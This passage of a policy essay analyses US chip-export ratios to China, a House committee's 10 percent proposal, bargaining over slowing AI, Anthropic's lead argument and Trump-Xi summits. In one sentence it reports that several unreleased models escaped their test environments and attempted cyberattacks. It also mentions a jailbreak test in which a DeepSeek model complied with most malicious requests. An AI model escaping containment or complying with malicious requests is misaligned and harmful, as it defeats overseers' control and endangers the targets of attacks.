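The reply is weaker on research. To enforce the draft's research restrictions, governments would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as legal bans, and they would be far less confident in the results than in a count of chips. If the restrictions failed, the published thresholds would remain equal while the two countries' actual capabilities diverged. Lowering the thresholds could compensate for a while, but each reduction would need the agreement of both governments, including the one whose researchers were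 ahead.

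## Chip-sale ratios and bargains over the pace of AI

In January 2026 the United States set a chip ratio through an export rule, without a treaty. American companies could apply to sell Nvidia's H200 chip in China as long as total sales there did not exceed half of sales in the United States. The rule did not require China's agreement, but China could refuse to import the chips, and it mostly did.

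### Half of American sales

The Commerce Department had presumed that it would reject any application to sell such powerful chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The limits apply to memory speed and total processing performance (TPP), the department's score for how much arithmetic a chip can do. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer designs are too powerful.

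To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must show that the combined TPP of a product sent to China and Macau "will be no more than 50 percent" of the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The count starts when the product first went on sale to Americans and ends on the day of the application. If Americans have bought 1 million of a chip since its launch, Chinese customers can buy up to 500,000, even if all the American purchases were made years ago. A chip that Nvidia designed for China and never sold in the United States would have an allowance of zero.

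The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The bureau wrote that these conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That goal concerns national totals, but the ratio applies to one product at a time.

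### From a sales ratio to a national ratio

Suppose the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much AI compute as China. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI developer Anthropic, cites a study that put the American lead at roughly 11 to 1 if Washington tightened its controls. Epoch AI's national shares imply a smaller lead, about 7 to 1.

If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and H200s make up a tenth of the American total, Americans have 0.9 units of H200s. China could then buy half that amount, 0.45 units, which would raise its total to 1.45 and cut the American lead from 9:1 to about 6.2:1. The result depends heavily on how much of America's compute consists of chips that China may also buy.

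| Share of American compute that is H200s | Lead if it starts at 9 to 1 | Lead if it starts at 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3 to 1 | 9.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 6.2 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 20% | 4.7 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 1.6 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

A limit of one chip for every two narrows any lead larger than two to one if China buys its full allowance. In the last row, the lead drops below two to one because China adds the H200s to the chips it already has.

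The last row is unrealistic, however, because American companies are buying newer chips that the rule does not let China buy. Once Americans stop buying H200s, China's allowance stops growing. If the United States then doubled its compute with newer chips while China stayed at 1.45 units, the American lead would rise from 6.2-to-1 to 12.4-to-1. The rule therefore lets China narrow the gap once, by an amount that depends on past American purchases. Whether the lead keeps shrinking after that depends mainly on the two countries' other chips.

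### Why few H200s reached China

Six months after the rule took effect, a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, China began to admit some of the chips under its own import licenses. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

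Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

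Those 600,000 chips would add roughly 30 percent to the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. That would reduce a 9-to-1 American lead to 6.9 to 1, or a 12-to-1 lead to 9.2 to 1, before counting any other chips the two countries have added since. Beijing turned the chips down, at least for now, because it wanted to depend less on American technology.

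China's own policy therefore held sales down in the fall of 2026 before the American ratio could, which makes the H200 rule a poor test of whether a 50 percent ceiling works. China's policy also suggests that its leaders value American chips less than a count of H100-equivalents would imply. A negotiator who offered more H200s in return for a concession might get very little.

### The House committee's 10 percent

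Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, had proposed a much stricter formula five months before the rule. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he asked for two limits, one on the quality of each chip and one on China's total (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

Under the quality limit, a "rolling technical threshold", the United States would sell only chips slightly better than the best ones China could mass-produce. The aim was to keep Chinese companies buying American hardware without giving them much of an improvement. American intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, so the threshold would move with Chinese technology instead of American. Suppose China's best chip scores 10 on some measure of performance and America's best scores 40. A rule that allowed sales at half the American level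 would let China buy a chip that scores 20, twice as good as its own. Moolenaar's threshold might allow 11. If China's best chip improved to 15, the threshold would rise to perhaps 16.

The second limit would hold China's total compute to 10 percent of America's, because many weaker chips can add up to a lot of computing power. Moolenaar wanted an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap", and a fixed ratio does widen the gap in absolute terms as America's total grows. If that total grew from 20 million chips to 40 million and China stayed at 10 percent, the difference would grow from 18 million to 36 million.

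| | January 2026 rule | House committee proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the ratio covers | Each product | China's total compute |
| Ceiling | 50% of American purchases | 10% of the American total |
| Best chip China could buy | Set by fixed American limits | Slightly better than China's own |
| If the American lead is 9 to 1 | Allows sales | Allows none, since China is at 11% |
| If the American lead is 12 to 1 | Allows sales | Allows sales worth up to 1.7% of the American total |

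The 10 percent limit is much harder to apply than the 50 percent one. Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would give China a ceiling of 1.44 million, and that China had about 2 million. But the letter defines China's total as its own production plus chips sold into the country, and does not specify whether smuggled chips count. If they do not, subtracting Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents leaves China with 1.34 million and room to buy about 100,000 more.

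The answer also depends on whether the limit applies to all the chips China owns or only to those it adds each year. Moolenaar wrote that American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025 and that Huawei could make at most 200,000. If all chips counted equally, an annual limit of 10 percent of the American total would have let China buy 1.2 million chips on top of Huawei's 200,000. Any government that adopted Moolenaar's percentage would need counting rules, as SALT did.

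Moolenaar's letter also endorsed Lutnick's goal of keeping more than half of the world's AI compute in the United States. All three percentages are easy to understand, unlike Kissinger's trades of launchers for MIRVs. They would also keep the United States ahead, which is more than Jackson had asked for.

Washington can set these limits without China's agreement, but they do not restrict Chinese production. If Huawei's output alone took China past 10 percent, the United States could stop selling chips but could not restore the ratio. A treaty could also limit Chinese production, but Beijing would have to accept the ratio publicly. Japan came to resent a published ratio of 60 percent, which was higher than either ceiling here.

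### What Washington received for the chips

The United States has used chip controls in trade talks, but the terms are unclear. In August 2025 the risk-analysis firm RANE (2025) reported that Washington had frozen new export controls while it negotiated with China. RANE compared this to Trump's first term, when the Commerce Department delayed further restrictions on Huawei until the two countries had signed a trade deal. It expected that Washington's willingness to ease controls would encourage Beijing to ask for more concessions, particularly on AI hardware.

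When Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce that October, Trump did not offer chips in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). About six weeks later he allowed H200 sales anyway, apparently without getting anything from China. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) likewise argued that the United States got little for chips that China did not want, and attributed the decision to fear of disrupting trade.

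On that reading, the United States allowed the chip sales partly in return for continued calm, including access to Chinese rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. But this would be an unwritten bargain, and neither the public nor legislators could check whether China had kept its side. The January rule itself mentions no Chinese concession. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's stated reason was that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

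The payment Trump did announce went to the US Treasury. JD Supra describes the December 8, 2025, decision as permission to sell the chips in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and the government collected the fee as a tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China. The deal exchanged unlike things at a clear price, but the other party was Nvidia and its customers, not the Chinese government.

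China's commitments on rare earths are vaguer. It restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. In September 2026 the White House said the two governments were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The statement implies that Washington still considered shipments too low, but without a published target, outsiders cannot say how far short they fell.

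The United States and China were more precise about tariffs. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China's commerce ministry said the two sides would cut tariffs "at equivalent scales", according to Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026). By September they were discussing reciprocal cuts on about $30 billion of goods. The two governments could measure the cuts in a common unit, dollars of trade, and chose to make them equal. The stakes were low, since most of the cuts were for goods such as farm products and holiday decorations.

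Washington and Beijing announced the results of the May summit in separate statements. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares them and finds that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability". Similarly, in 1972 Soviet and American negotiators gave different reasons for the same unequal numbers.

### A deal that leaves China second

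By the fall of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Several unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) consider how the United States could get China to slow down too. They argue that China will reject any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to bring about a mutual deal by threatening to "throttle" China.

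Putnam's point that governments compare an agreement with having no agreement helps explain how such a threat could work. Suppose China values an open race at 50, because it might win, a mutual slowdown at 45, and a deal that fixes it in second place at 25. China would refuse both deals. If American pressure lowered the value of racing to 30, China would accept the mutual slowdown but still refuse permanent second place.

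The threat gives China a reason to sign mutual terms that are worth having. But if the United States could lower the value of racing to 20, China would prefer even second place to no deal. An American government with that much power might be tempted to demand a permanent lead. China could then sign and wait for a chance to leave the agreement, as Japan did. Trager's argument about settlements that appear forced is another reason for caution.

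The value of the threat also depends on what Washington can withhold. Beijing had already kept most H200s out of the mainland, so a threat to stop selling them would have little effect. Chinese companies' freedom to rent better chips abroad probably matters more. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also covers exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

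The new rule could slow Chinese developers in much the way Goldstein and Salib have in mind. But it would work as a bargaining tool only if Washington offered to lift it in return for an agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls and names no Chinese concession that would end it.

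### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic wants tighter controls for a different reason, which is to secure a lead over China for the United States and its allies. In May 2026 it argued that they could be 12 to 24 months ahead in AI capability by 2028, but that they would have to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of data centers abroad and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models.

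The company is mainly concerned that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced AI for repression and military power. It also thinks a close race would be less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for defeating safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

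These figures support the worry about Chinese safety practices, but they do not show that a larger American lead would improve those practices. Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, because the lead gives it influence. Gan's model supports part of this argument, since in the model a follower that starts further behind needs longer to catch up if it cheats.

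But a lead helps in bargaining only if the other side can gain something by agreeing. Goldstein and Salib would threaten pressure to get a mutual deal, but Anthropic does not propose to relax the controls if China accepts limits. If Beijing expected the controls to stay either way, they would give it no reason to slow down.

The two positions could be compatible if the lead were temporary. Anthropic calls for a "near-term lead", and a government could build one and then trade part of it for inspections and a shared limit. Domestic politics would make that trade difficult, because legislators who had heard for years that national security depended on a 24-month lead would have to approve a treaty that reduced it. Carter faced a similar problem in 1979, when more Americans wanted superiority than equality.

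Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. The lead may be harder to secure than Anthropic expected in May, two months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The two governments' talks have been much less ambitious. Before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss the pace of AI, starting with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns. Instead, they agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI in general is "super intelligence") on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"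 dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on remote access took effect. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

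BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting that the two leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua mentions no agreement on guardrails, so that claim needs better support. Xinhua also does not report whether the dialogue met by its November deadline.

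The reported results of the September and November summits include no numerical limit on chips, training runs or capability. An incident channel does not need one, because it can be useful even if one country has ten times as many chips as the other. It also does not require either leader to tell a domestic audience who came out ahead.

Some Chinese officials and advisers may be wary of going further. When an American columnist in Beijing raised US-Soviet nuclear cooperation as a model, the reply was "That did not end well for the Soviet Union", according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).
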